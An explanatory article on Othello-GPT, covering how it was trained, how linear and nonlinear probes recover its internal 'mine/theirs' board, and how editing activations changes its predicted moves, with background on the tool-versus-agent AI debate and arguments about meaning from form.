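# Othello-GPT's internal board and the difference between a world model and a planner

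## Othello, the transformer trained on it, and the two disputes of 2022

Othello-GPT is a small neural network that continues lists of moves from the board game Othello. Kenneth Li and five co-authors trained it on such lists alone, without showing it the board or telling it the rules. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) reported that the network nonetheless computes which squares are empty, black or white, and uses this internal board to choose legal moves. The paper is often cited in arguments about whether language models have a model of the world, though few people read it as evidence that such models search, plan or have goals.

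### The game and one position

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each disc is black on one side and white on the other. A move is legal only if one or more enemy discs stand in an unbroken straight line (across, down or diagonal) between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour. The World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello* calls this "outflanking". The player then turns the outflanked discs over. When neither side can move, the side with more discs wins.

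Start with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. (Tournament players start with the colours swapped, which gives the same game in mirror image.) Black moves first and has four options: C5, D6, E3 and F4. Suppose Black plays E3. The white disc on E4 now stands between E3 and E5, so it turns black. White answers with D3, which traps D4 between D3 and D5 and turns it white. Black is to move again, and the middle of the board looks like this:

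| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | legal | | |
| 3 | legal | white | black |
| 4 | legal | white | black |
| 5 | legal | white | black |
| 6 | legal | | |

Black's only legal moves are C2, C3, C4, C5 and C6. C3, C4 and C5 trap white discs along a row, while C2 and C6 each trap one along a diagonal that ends at E4. D2 is also next to a white disc, but it is illegal because there is no black disc farther along column D to complete the trap.

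Anything that receives only the list of moves can tell at once which squares hold discs, but to get their colours it has to replay the game or do something equivalent. D4, for example, holds a disc from the start, so nobody plays there and it never appears in the list. Yet its disc began black and turned white on the second move. It will turn black again if Black now plays C3, C4 or C5, and stay white after C2 or C6. A move can also flip discs far away. If Black holds A5 and White holds B5 to G5, a black disc on H5 flips all six.

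Li and colleagues chose Othello because its rules are simpler than those of chess, yet it still has far too many possible games to store. In *Othello is Solved*, Takizawa (2023) estimates that there are about 10^58 possible games and about 10^28 possible positions.

### The network and its training

A language model receives a sequence of tokens (usually words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. For Othello-GPT, a token is a move. The vocabulary has 60 entries, one for each square except the four in the centre. Each entry is only an index number, so the network would have to learn from the games that C4 is next to B4.

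Othello-GPT is a transformer, the design behind current language models. Given a list of moves such as "E3, D3", it first looks up a vector of 512 numbers for each move. That vector begins the *residual stream* at that place in the list, a running total that every layer reads from and adds to. In each of the network's eight layers, eight attention heads work in parallel, each bringing in a weighted mix of information from the same or earlier places in the list. A further small computation then transforms the result at each place separately. After the eighth layer, a final step converts the vector at the last place into 60 scores, and those into probabilities for the next move. The numbers computed along the way are the network's *activations*, and researchers look for an internal board in them.

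All the weights start out random. For each move in each training game, the training procedure nudges them so as to reduce

−log p(move actually played | all moves before it),

which is the cross-entropy loss of ordinary language modelling. If the games consist of random legal moves, the way to make this loss small in the position above is to give C2, C3, C4, C5 and C6 about a fifth of the probability each and every other square next to none. No term in the loss refers to a board or rewards a win. Li's 2023 essay for The Gradient, *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?*, draws the contrast with AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, whose designers built in as much of the rules and board structure as they could because they wanted it to win.

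Li and colleagues trained two versions of the network, each on a different collection of games. They trained the synthetic model on 20 million computer-generated games of random legal moves and held back about 3.8 million more for testing. For the championship model, they combined 7,605 games between strong human players from one online archive with 132,921 from another, shuffled them, and kept a fifth for testing. That left roughly 112,000 games for training, less than a hundredth as many as the synthetic model had.

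### How often the moves are legal

For every position in the held-back games, Li and colleagues checked whether the move the network gave the highest probability was legal.

| Network | Illegal top predictions |
|---|---|
| Synthetic model | 0.01% |
| Championship model | 5.17% |
| Untrained network | 93.29% |

This measure is forgiving in one respect, because when five moves are legal, a network passes by predicting any one of them, even if it assigns the other four zero probability.

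The championship games are both fewer and more purposeful than the random ones, and either difference could explain the gap between the two trained models. Work on chess suggests that quantity matters a good deal. In the direct precursor of the Othello study, *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) trained a 12-layer transformer on chess games written as pairs of squares, so that "f1b5" moves whatever stands on f1 to b5. When the network is given a game followed by the single token "f1", its next token has to be a square that the piece on f1 can reach. To get this right, it needs, in effect, to have kept track of which piece that is and what stands in its way. The network named a legal square 74.0% of the time after 15,000 training games, 92.9% after 50,000 and 97.7% after 200,000.

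Toshniwal and colleagues concluded from the network's outputs that transformers can learn to track the pieces. They did not examine what form the tracking takes inside the network, a question Li and colleagues took up. Work on chess has continued separately. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) is a benchmark of ten million games on which researchers train models to output the full position after every move, to compare network designs.

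Othello-GPT is unlikely to have simply memorized games. A game has at most 60 moves, so 10^58 possible games implies about nine options per move. At that rate, 20 million games could cover every possible sequence for only the first seven or eight moves, or somewhat more in practice because the opening offers fewer options. Li and colleagues also tested for memorization directly by training a network on another 20 million games, none of which began with C5. This excluded one of the four opening moves, and with it a quarter of the game tree, but the network's top prediction was still illegal only 0.02% of the time.

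Different orders of moves can lead to the same board, as Li and colleagues concede in a footnote, so some positions from the missing quarter will have appeared in training through other games. They answer that the network only ever receives moves, and it had not received these sequences. The network might also have exploited a symmetry, since swapping letters and numbers turns any game that opens with C5 into a legal game that opens with E3. But nothing in the index numbers marks the two squares as equivalent, so a network that used the symmetry would already have learned some geometry. The test does rule out the idea that Othello-GPT looks up whole games, but the network could still rely on many smaller regularities that it learned from the other three quarters of the tree and that also hold in the missing one.

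### Surface statistics

The first dispute was about those smaller regularities. Li and colleagues call them "surface statistics", meaning a long list of correlations among tokens that do not reflect the process that produced the sequence. In Othello these might include which openings are common, or that corner squares tend to be played late. A model could predict moves with some accuracy from such facts without any internal representation of the board.

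By 2022 there were good reasons to suspect that language models worked this way. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, cite an experiment by Niven and Kao on BERT, a Google language model that had scored surprisingly well on a test of understanding arguments. When the experimenters added examples that negated part of the originals, so that certain words no longer predicted the right answer, BERT's score fell to chance.

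Bender and Koller argue that, in principle, a system trained only on text does not get enough signal to learn meaning. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and the communicative intents that people use them to evoke, a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), and text supplies only the expressions. Their best-known illustration is an octopus that taps an undersea telegraph cable between two islands. It becomes very good at predicting how one islander replies to the other, then cuts the cable and takes over one side of the conversation. It handles small talk well, but when the remaining islander writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus has nothing useful to send because it has never linked the word "stick" to a stick.

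Another of their thought experiments concerns a model trained on program code without any inputs or outputs. Critics replied that real code contains tests, such as `assert x == 3`, which reveal what expressions evaluate to. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) formalized that reply in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*. They suppose a learner that can query whether any two expressions have the same value in any given context. The learner succeeds if it can assign each expression a representation that can be used to tell whether two expressions are equal in any given context.

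The outcome depends on the language. A language is strongly transparent if each expression has the same value in every context where it is valid. In such a language, the learner can succeed by brute force. It goes through all strings in a fixed order, stops at the first one that equals the expression, and uses that string's position in the order as the representation. Two expressions get the same number exactly when they have the same value.

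This no longer holds once a language has variables. Merrill and colleagues construct a family of small Python-like languages in which a function returns whether *n* is less than a constant M, where M is a different number in each language and infinite in one of them. A learner that finds the function true for every *n* it checks still cannot tell whether M is infinite or just above the largest value it checked, so no finite number of checks settles what the function means. Merrill and colleagues make no strong claims about how this carries over to natural language, though they expect natural language to be, if anything, harder than code.

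Taken strictly, neither argument rules out a representation of the board inside Othello-GPT. The impossibility proof requires unlimited contexts, and Othello has a finite number of games. Bender and Koller's argument concerns what lies outside the text. The board lies outside the list of moves, but the list completely determines it, whereas no collection of English sentences determines the world in that way. Othello can test the empirical suspicion that training on prediction yields only surface statistics, even when there is something better to learn.

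### Tool AI and agent AI

The second dispute was older and came from people worried about the dangers of advanced AI. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained why he would not recommend donations to the Singularity Institute, a research charity that later became MIRI. He objected, among other things, that the institute assumed a powerful AI would be an agent, when it could well be a tool (Karnofsky 2012). His example was Google Maps, which considers many routes, scores them and displays the best one, leaving the driver free to ignore it.

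Karnofsky distinguished a tool from an agent with two short sets of instructions. Both begin by calculating which action A would maximize some parameter P, given the data. The tool then summarizes the calculation for a user, while the agent carries out A. He thought the first step would usually be separable from the second, as it is in most software, and that a tool would have no reason to deceive anyone.

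On this definition a tool already does much of what people fear in an agent, since it generates candidate actions and ranks them by their results, but it does not carry them out. In his *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the institute wrote that a Google Maps for every problem would need four components that nobody yet knew how to build: a grasp of what the user wants, a world-model for predicting the consequences of actions, a planning element that finds a good action without trying them all, and a way to explain the answer. He expected tools and agents to be much more alike internally than externally. He listed the world-model and the planning element as separate components, so finding one in a system does not amount to finding the other.

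In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the essayist Gwern defined a tool more narrowly, as an AI confined to inferential tasks such as classification and prediction while humans approve and execute every action. Gwern expected such systems to lose out to agents for two reasons. The first is economic. If a human accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, improving the algorithm can at most double the system's speed. The second is that a system that can choose its own data, or decide how long to compute, will also learn and predict better. Gwern adds that an agent can always fall back on answering questions, so it should never do worse than a tool, at least if it has enough data to learn when not to act.

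Karnofsky had moved somewhat in the same direction by then. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he wrote that the rise of deep learning and reinforcement learning had made him see a greater risk that the tool approach would prove infeasible. Eleven years after the original post, a forum thread titled *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* revisited the question. Its opening post credited Karnofsky with more or less foreseeing generative AI, but judged that Gwern's forecast was winning because companies were turning their text generators into agents as fast as they could.

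Othello-GPT is about as pure a tool in Gwern's sense as one could build. It outputs probabilities for the next move, and its training never rewarded it for winning. Karnofsky's definition fits it less well, because its training doesn't require it to calculate which move would maximize anything. But Gwern later noted that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could imitate agents well although it had learned only by predicting text. The championship model is a similar case on a smaller scale, because it learned to predict the moves of people who were trying to win. A network that looked ahead as they did might predict those moves better.

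## Reading the board from the network's activations

If Othello-GPT has computed the board, the board must be somewhere in its activations, the 512 numbers that each layer produces after every move. These numbers are unlabeled, so researchers usually look for such information with a *probe*, a small classifier they train to predict one fact, such as whether C4 is black, from a network's activations.

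Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. They ran Othello-GPT on games, recorded its activations after each move, and paired them with the true board, which they computed with ordinary code. They trained the probes on four fifths of these pairs and tested them on the rest. The training changed only the probes' weights, not Othello-GPT's.

The simpler kind of probe is linear. If **x** is the activation vector, it computes

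p = softmax(W**x**),

where W holds 512 weights for each of the three answers. Each answer gets a score, which is a weighted sum of the activations, and the softmax function turns the three scores into probabilities. In geometric terms, each answer has a direction in the 512-dimensional space, and its score measures how far **x** points that way. A linear probe can add up evidence, but it cannot detect, for example, that exactly one of two features is present.

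A nonlinear probe has a hidden layer in between:

p = softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂**x**)).

W₂ produces a set of weighted sums, ReLU replaces the negative ones with zero, and W₁ combines what is left into three scores. This small addition lets the probe do its own calculation as well as read the activations, and much of the argument over Othello-GPT's board has been about this addition.

### What the probes recovered

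A probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong 52.95% of the time. A better baseline is a probe trained on the same network with its initial random weights. A random network's activations still depend on the moves, so a probe can recover something about the board from them. Comparing against this baseline shows how much more a probe recovers once the network has learned to predict moves. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers after each of the eight layers.

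| Layer | Linear, untrained | Linear, championship | Linear, synthetic | Nonlinear, untrained | Nonlinear, championship | Nonlinear, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7 | 24.2 | 21.9 | 25.5 | 12.8 | 11.3 |
| 2 | 27.1 | 23.8 | 20.5 | 25.4 | 10.3 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 27.6 | 23.7 | 20.4 | 25.5 | 9.5 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 28.0 | 23.6 | 20.6 | 25.8 | 9.4 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 28.3 | 23.6 | 21.1 | 26.0 | 9.8 | 2.4 |
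| 6 | 28.5 | 23.7 | 21.6 | 26.2 | 10.5 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 28.7 | 23.8 | 22.2 | 26.2 | 11.4 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 28.9 | 24.3 | 23.1 | 26.4 | 12.4 | 4.6 |

The linear probes' error rate never falls below 20%, about 13 wrong squares per board, and is only a few points lower on the trained networks than on the untrained one. When the probes have a hidden layer, their error rate falls to 1.7% on the synthetic model, about one square per board, and to 9.4% on the championship model, about six squares. On the untrained network it stays near 26%.

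Li and colleagues also found that probe accuracy for a square is lower just after the square changes, rises, and then falls again when the state is old. They took this to mean that the network needs time to register a change and later loses some of the information. They concluded from the gap between the two kinds of probe that the network represented the board, but in a form that was "nonlinear in an essential way".

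### Whether the probe computes the board itself

A powerful enough probe could find a board that the network never computed. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda gives the extreme case of a much more powerful model used as the probe, which could extract the list of moves from the activations and replay the game from scratch. Hewitt and Liang (2019) make the general point in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if a representation preserves all of its input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still includes this caution when discussing the original Othello result.

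Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to measure the danger that a probe succeeds by memorizing labels. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random label, so "dog" might always be number 14. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can only get them right by memorizing them. *Selectivity* is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

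| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The hidden layer raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and by 21.6 on the meaningless one. Shrinking it from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 while barely reducing accuracy. Dropout, the usual way to restrain a probe, did not reliably help.

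*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as the check on high probe accuracy. The weakness of this test is its assumption that a representation cannot already contain the random labels, so any success in predicting them must come from the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that one probing method scored 74.48% on a control task. It was the worst of the methods compared by selectivity, but the paper's other tests supported the opposite conclusion.

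The relevant control for Othello-GPT is the untrained network, where the probe's hidden layer reduces the error by only one to three points, compared with 11 to 20 on the synthetic model. So a probe of this size cannot replay a game from every scrambled record of the moves, and training must have put something useful into the activations. This may still be less than a board, because the network might compute most of what is needed and leave the last step to the probe.

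### Mine and theirs

In 2023, Nanda, an interpretability researcher, spent about 20 hours on the synthetic model. He suspected that the nonlinear probe was more powerful than necessary. Chris Olah, another interpretability researcher, had predicted that the probe was computing something on top of a linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, a co-author of the original paper, expected a truly nonlinear one.

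The clue came from neurons that were active on every other move. One neuron in layer 5 seemed to respond to a white disc on D1 together with a black disc on E2 on odd-numbered moves, and to the same pattern with the colours swapped on even-numbered moves. In both cases, the disc on D1 belonged to the opponent and the disc on E2 to the player about to move. Nanda then trained a linear probe only on positions with Black to move, and it was almost perfect. It also worked fairly well on positions with White to move once its answers for the two colours were swapped, though its results were worst in the corners. A probe trained only on White's turns had nearly the same directions with the signs reversed.

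So the network encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, rather than whether it is black. This makes sense in hindsight, because Othello-GPT predicts moves for both sides and the rules are the same for both. A network that represents discs as "mine" and "theirs" therefore needs only one procedure for finding legal moves.

In the position from the first section, D4 holds a white disc and Black is to move, so the disc is "theirs". If Black plays C2, the disc stays white and becomes "mine", because it is now White's turn. If Black plays C4 instead, the disc turns black and is still "theirs", because White is to move. The encoded value therefore reverses after every move that leaves the disc alone and stays the same when a move flips it.

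A linear probe cannot separate black discs from white ones when the activations encode each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. For an occupied square, let *m* be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *s* be +1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black exactly when *m* × *s* = +1. If the activations contain *m* along one direction and *s* along another, a linear probe can compute only a score of the form *am* + *bs* + *k*, which should be positive for black discs and negative for white ones.

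| Disc belongs to | To move | True colour | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player to move | Black | black | *a* + *b* + *k* |
| Opponent | White | black | −*a* − *b* + *k* |
| Player to move | White | white | *a* − *b* + *k* |
| Opponent | Black | white | −*a* + *b* + *k* |

The two scores for black discs must be positive and the two for white discs must be negative, but each pair adds up to 2*k*, so no choice of weights works. A probe could get three of the four cases right, but ordinary training does not produce such a probe. If the four cases are equally common, the cross-entropy loss is lowest when *a*, *b* and *k* are all zero, and the probe then gives each colour a probability of one half in every case.

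A probe with a hidden layer avoids the obstacle because it can compute whether *m* and *s* agree. Nanda conjectured that the original nonlinear probe had learned to do this. If so, the objection about strong probes was correct but mattered little, because the probe supplied only one fact, whose turn it is, which is the same for all 64 squares, and did not have to work out any flips.

### Why the linear probes were wrong about a quarter of the time

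The same account predicts roughly how badly a linear black/white probe should do. It should find the occupied squares, which the list of moves gives away directly, and then have little to go on for the colours. The board holds four discs at the start and gains one with each move. Over moves 1 to 59 that averages 34 discs on 64 squares, or 53%, which agrees with the 52.95% error from always answering "empty". (A footnote by Li and colleagues gives that error as 47%, apparently by confusing it with the share of empty squares.)

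A probe that correctly identified every occupied square but assigned colours at random would therefore have an error rate of about 26.5%, half of 53%. The linear probes had error rates of 26.7% to 28.9% on the untrained network and 20.4% to 24.3% on the trained networks. Weak information about colour would explain why the latter did a little better than random assignment. Occupancy thus accounts for most of the linear black/white probes' accuracy.

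### The linear board

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) tested the new labels more systematically. Their linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached between 90.9% and 99.6% accuracy, depending on the layer. With the old labels of black, white and empty, linear probes levelled off at 75% and nonlinear probes peaked at 98.7%, slightly below the best linear probe with the new labels. Accuracy fell toward the end of the game, and they could not tell whether the network computes late boards less accurately or needs them less.

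For comparison, always choosing the most common state of each square at each move number gives 61.8%. Nanda and colleagues report an untrained baseline of 34% to 37%, which is hard to interpret because it is worse than always answering "empty" and far below what the earlier probes recovered from random weights.

The new labels make the task easier by providing the probe with whose turn it is, but they provide no other information. Anyone who has the mine/theirs board and knows whose turn it is can immediately write down the black/white board, and both versions require knowing which discs have flipped.

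When a linear probe fails, the information may be absent, or the researcher may have probed for the wrong quantity. Li and colleagues probed for black and white pieces because people see the board that way, and this made a simple representation look complicated. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of projecting our preconceptions, and they doubt that "linear" is always a well-defined property. For example, a network that models gravity might have a neuron whose activation is proportional to the square of the distance between two bodies. It would represent squared distance, the quantity in Newton's law, linearly, but it would represent distance nonlinearly.

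They also found that the network linearly represents which discs the latest move flipped. Most squares do not flip on a given move, so a probe could achieve high accuracy by always predicting "not flipped". They therefore reported the F1 score, which is high only if the probe finds most of the flipped discs and raises few false alarms. It peaked at 97.1 out of 100.

The flips are the difference between one board and the next. A person would naturally keep a board and update it after each move, but Othello-GPT is a transformer with only eight layers, so it cannot carry out up to 60 updates one after another, and it has to compute the board for every point in the game in parallel. For this reason, Nanda and colleagues considered the flipped feature unexpected, and they saw it as a hint about how the network computes the board.

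### One board or 192 separate facts

Linear probing yields three directions for each of the 64 squares, 192 in all. On their own, these directions could be unrelated, with no sign that C4 and C5 are the same kind of thing or lie next to each other. When Li and colleagues plotted their probes' weights, the squares formed a rough grid, but the untrained network also produced a grid, though a more jumbled one.

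Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, tried a more structured probe. It learns one vector **r** for each square and one vector **f** for each of the three states (empty, current player, opponent). It also learns a linear map that turns the activations into a matrix B. The score for a given state on a given square is then

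**r**ᵀ B **f**.

The probe must use the same three state vectors for every square and the same 64 square vectors for every state. Despite this restriction, it matched the 99% accuracy of the ordinary linear probes, with 56,582 parameters instead of 98,304. The state vectors need only two dimensions, one separating empty from occupied squares and the other separating the current player's discs from the opponent's. The square vectors lie on a curved surface that preserves the rows and columns of the board.

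The 192 directions implied by Lee and colleagues' probe closely matched those of separately trained linear probes. Lee and colleagues chose the factored form, so its success does not prove that the network itself uses square and state vectors. But forcing 192 unrelated directions into this form would reduce accuracy. The smaller probe is also less likely to be computing the board itself instead of reading it from the network's activations.

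### How much the moves give away

An accuracy of 99% sounds close to perfect, but part of it comes cheaply. Many squares are empty, and many discs still have the colour they had when a player placed them. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how much. He proposes comparing every probe with a *floor*, the best accuracy that the same kind of classifier can reach from a simple description of the input, and with a *ceiling*, the best that the full input allows. What counts is the share of the gap that the probe closes:

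(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The highest possible accuracy for Othello is 100%, because the moves determine the board. Garg built three baselines, none of which simulates flips. The simplest uses only the square and the move number, and is 62% accurate. Adding the most recent four moves raises this to 66%. The richest baseline records whether anybody has played on the square, which player did so and how many moves ago. This is the board as it would look if discs never changed colour, and it gives 80% for black/white labels and 81% for mine/theirs. On occupied squares alone it is right about 65% of the time, so who placed a disc is a useful but poor guide to who owns it now.

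Garg then trained new probes on the synthetic model, using 1,000 random games.

| Labels and probe | Floor | Probe | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black/white, linear | 80% | 74.5% | none (below the floor) |
| Black/white, nonlinear | 80% | 89.2% | 45% |
| Mine/theirs, linear | 81% | 98.6% | 92% |

Even the best linear black/white probe from Li and colleagues, at 79.6%, does no better than the floor of about 81% that can be reached without flipping any discs. The mine/theirs probe reaches 98.6%, and the 17 or 18 points it gains over the floor reflect flips. It gets about one square wrong per board, compared with about 12 for the floor.

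A second test gave the same result. Garg trained linear probes on the placement record alone and then on the record plus the activations. Adding the activations raised accuracy by 18 points with mine/theirs labels but made no improvement with black/white labels.

The 45% for the nonlinear probe is probably too low. Garg had only about 4,700 training positions per square, fewer than in the original work, and notes that this makes his probe scores lower bounds. Measured against the same floor, the original probe's 98.3% closes about nine tenths of the gap, although the two probes were tested on different games. But the 45% could also be too high, because a floor that approximated flips by rules of thumb would be higher than 81%, and nobody has established how much higher. The comparison therefore shows that the activations reflect the flips, but not that the network works them out by anything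 like replaying the game.

### Other networks

Most of this evidence comes from a single network, the synthetic model that Li and colleagues released. *MetaOthello* (2026) extends it to networks trained on Othello with altered rules or on a mixture of games. Linear mine/yours/empty probes also work on these networks, though less well in early layers and in the mixed-game networks.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello (GPT-2, T5, Bart, Flan-T5, Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5). After training on the full synthetic data, fewer than 0.1% of each model's top predictions were illegal. When the models had to predict two moves in a row, their error rates were about 3% to 6%. Pretraining on ordinary text did not reliably help, and it often hurt when there was little Othello data. After 2,000 synthetic games, GPT-2's error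 rate was 49.2% when trained from scratch and 74.4% when trained from its pretrained weights.

They distrust probes, which can pick up spurious correlations and reveal little about how a representation fits together as a whole, so they compared the models with one another instead. They took the final-layer activations of two models on the same games, found the linear map that best aligned one set with the other, and measured the cosine similarity between the aligned sets. The similarities ranged from 69% to 97%, where 100% means that the vectors point in the same direction.

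Yuan and Søgaard consider this much stronger evidence for an internal board than the earlier probing. That is doubtful, because the comparison never involves the true board. Two networks that only recorded which moves had been played could align just as well. The models they aligned were also trained on only 20,000 games each, and those trained on synthetic games still predicted illegal moves 24% to 38% of the time. In the abstract, Yuan and Søgaard mention up to 99% accuracy in "unsupervised grounding", but none of the paper's tables includes such a measurement. The study is good evidence that many kinds of transformer can learn to make legal moves, but the mine/theirs probes remain better evidence for an internal board.

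### Decodable but perhaps unused

Even a perfect probe shows only that the activations and the board vary together, and the network may never use the board that the probe finds. It might, for instance, check each empty square directly for lines of discs that a move there would outflank. The results of those checks would depend on the colours of the discs, so a probe might be able to recover the colours from them even if no later step of the network used a board.

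Probes can also find more than the board. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) trained linear probes that separate legal from illegal moves in Othello-GPT's activations. Further probes distinguish moves onto occupied squares, moves that outflank nothing, and moves that would be legal only for the other player. The activations therefore contain the board, the latest flips and the legality of moves, but probing alone cannot show which of these the network computes from the others. Cao and colleagues add that reading out positions one at a time shows little about whether the network has captured the rules that lead from one position to the next.

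To test whether the predicted moves depend on the encoded board, researchers have to change that board while the network is running, leave the list of moves unchanged, and see whether the predictions match the new board or the old one.

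## Changing the board inside the network and watching its moves

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, give a simple case in which a probe finds a board that the network never uses. In their example, one part of a layer's activations contains the board, but all later layers use only the other part. A probe would recover the board perfectly, yet erasing it would not change the network's output. The three researchers think this could easily happen in practice, because activations have so many dimensions that some linear map is likely to pick out some simple fact about the world.

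The same paper describes an earlier experiment on a network trained to continue Amazon reviews one character at a time. A single neuron in that network tracked whether the review was favourable. The network wrote negative reviews when researchers held the neuron at zero and positive ones when they held it at one. In Othello the test can be much more precise, because the rules determine exactly which moves each change should make legal or illegal.

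### Turning over D4

Take the position from the first section, in which Black has played E3, White has answered D3, and Black is to move. Now suppose the disc on D4 were black instead of white:

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | legal | newly legal | |
| 3 | legal | white | black |
| 4 | no longer legal | black | black |
| 5 | legal | white | black |
| 6 | legal | newly legal | |

C4 was legal only because it trapped D4, so it becomes illegal. D2 and D6 become legal because they now trap D3 and D5, respectively, against D4. C2, C3, C5 and C6 stay legal because they do not depend on D4. If Othello-GPT uses its internal board, changing D4 on that board should shift probability from C4 to D2 and D6 without affecting the other four moves, even though the input is still "E3, D3".

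Li and colleagues made such changes with their nonlinear probe, in four steps:

1. Run the network on the list of moves up to a chosen layer, and take the activation vector **x** at the last move.
2. Apply the probe p to **x** and compare its answer with the desired board B′, which differs from the true board on one square. The cross-entropy loss L(p(**x**), B′) is large as long as the probe still reads D4 as white.
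3. Change the activations by **x**′ = **x** − α ∂L(p(**x**), B′)/∂**x**, and repeat until the probe reads D4 as black. The derivative points in the direction in which the loss grows fastest, so subtracting a small multiple α of it makes the loss smaller.
4. Put **x**′ back into the network, let the next layer compute, and edit its output in the same way. Continue to the last layer.

Training adjusts the probe's weights to fit the activations. Step 3 uses the same procedure but keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the activations instead.

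The edits have to continue through the later layers because attention heads keep bringing in information from earlier positions in the move list, where the activations still reflect the original game. In one example, Li and colleagues flipped a disc on C4, and the next layer flipped it back. After they repeated the edit in later layers, the network stopped undoing it.

The starting layer matters too. The earliest layers do not yet contain a reliable board, so editing them does damage. If the edits start too late, the probe detects the new board, but too few layers remain to compute the moves that follow from it. Starting at layer 4 and editing five layers worked best. Li and colleagues also tried penalizing changes to the other 63 squares, but this did not clearly help.

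### A thousand reachable boards and a thousand unreachable ones

Checking whether the network's top prediction is legal, as in the first section, would rarely show whether an edit had worked. Changing one disc alters only about two legal moves on average, so a network unaffected by the edit would usually still predict a move that is legal on both boards. Li and colleagues therefore compared whole sets of moves. If N moves are legal on the edited board, they took the network's N highest-ranked moves and added up the false positives (illegal moves among them) and the false negatives (legal moves missing from them).

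In the D4 example, N is six. A network that ignored the edit would rank the five old moves first and some other square sixth. C4 would be a false positive, and at least one of D2 and D6 would be missing. The network would make two errors if the sixth square were D2 or D6, and four otherwise.

Li and colleagues ran this test on 1,000 positions that can arise in legal play and 1,000 that cannot.

| Positions | Average errors without an edit | Average errors with the edit |
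|---|---|---|
| Reachable | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Unreachable | 2.59 | 0.06 |

Both sets being compared have N members, so every false positive comes with a false negative. An average error of 0.12 therefore means about 60 wrong moves in 1,000 positions, so the predicted set was exactly right in at least about 940 of them. For the unreachable boards, it was exactly right in at least about 970.

The edited D4 board is unreachable. D3 and E3 can both be filled in the first two moves only if Black plays E3 and White plays D3, and White's move always turns D4 white.

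Unreachable boards are a stronger test than reachable ones. If a board is reachable, another sequence of moves leads to it, and the edit might work by making the activations resemble those that follow that sequence. The network could then use what it had learned about similar games. No sequence leads to an unreachable board, so the network has no similar game to use and must compute the legal moves from the discs themselves.

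The test provides less evidence about how the network gets from discs to moves. Even on an impossible board, most small patterns also occur in training games. For example, an empty D2, a white D3 and a black D4 must have occurred together in a great many of them. A network with hundreds of separate rules, each reading a few squares of the internal board, could pass the test as easily as one with a single general procedure for finding trapped lines.

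### Editing along a single direction

Nanda was suspicious of using gradient descent to change a probe's output because it is powerful enough to push activations far from anything the network normally produces. If the nonlinear probe computes a disc's colour from whether the disc is "mine" and whose turn it is, as he conjectured, gradient descent could make it classify D4 as black by changing the network's representation of either fact. The low error counts suggest that it mostly changed whether the disc was "mine", because a network that represented the wrong player as next to move would predict the wrong moves.

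The linear board allows an edit without this ambiguity. Let **d** be the direction, of length one, that separates "D4 is mine" from "D4 is theirs". The product **x**·**d** measures how far the activations point that way. Nanda reversed its sign and multiplied it by a scale *s*:

**x**′ = **x** − (1 + *s*)(**x**·**d**)**d**.

With *s* = 1 this is a reflection, which changes only one of the 512 coordinates. On the first game he tried, a single reflection after layer 4 changed the network's predicted legal moves as the rules require.

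Later attempts needed more care because the scale of the edit, which Nanda varied from 0 to 16, mattered considerably. One edit that failed after layer 4 worked after layer 3, and flipping two discs at once had a weaker and more fragile effect. Newly legal moves also tended to remain less likely than other legal moves. Nanda gives typical log probabilities of about −2 for legal moves and −11 for illegal ones, so an edit that raises a move from −11 to −4 makes it about a thousand times more likely, but still only about a seventh as likely as an ordinary legal move. He had only a handful of case studies and called this the weakest part of his investigation.

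Nanda and colleagues then ran the linear edit on a benchmark of 1,000 positions. To edit a square, they added a multiple of its "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the residual stream at several layers. The "empty" direction let them test erasing a disc, which was new.

| Edit | Errors without an edit | Gradient edit | Adding a direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn a disc over | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
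| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Simple addition worked as well as gradient descent for flipping discs, and better for erasing them. Erasing is a severe test because every move adds a disc, so no sequence of moves of the same length leads to a board with one fewer disc.

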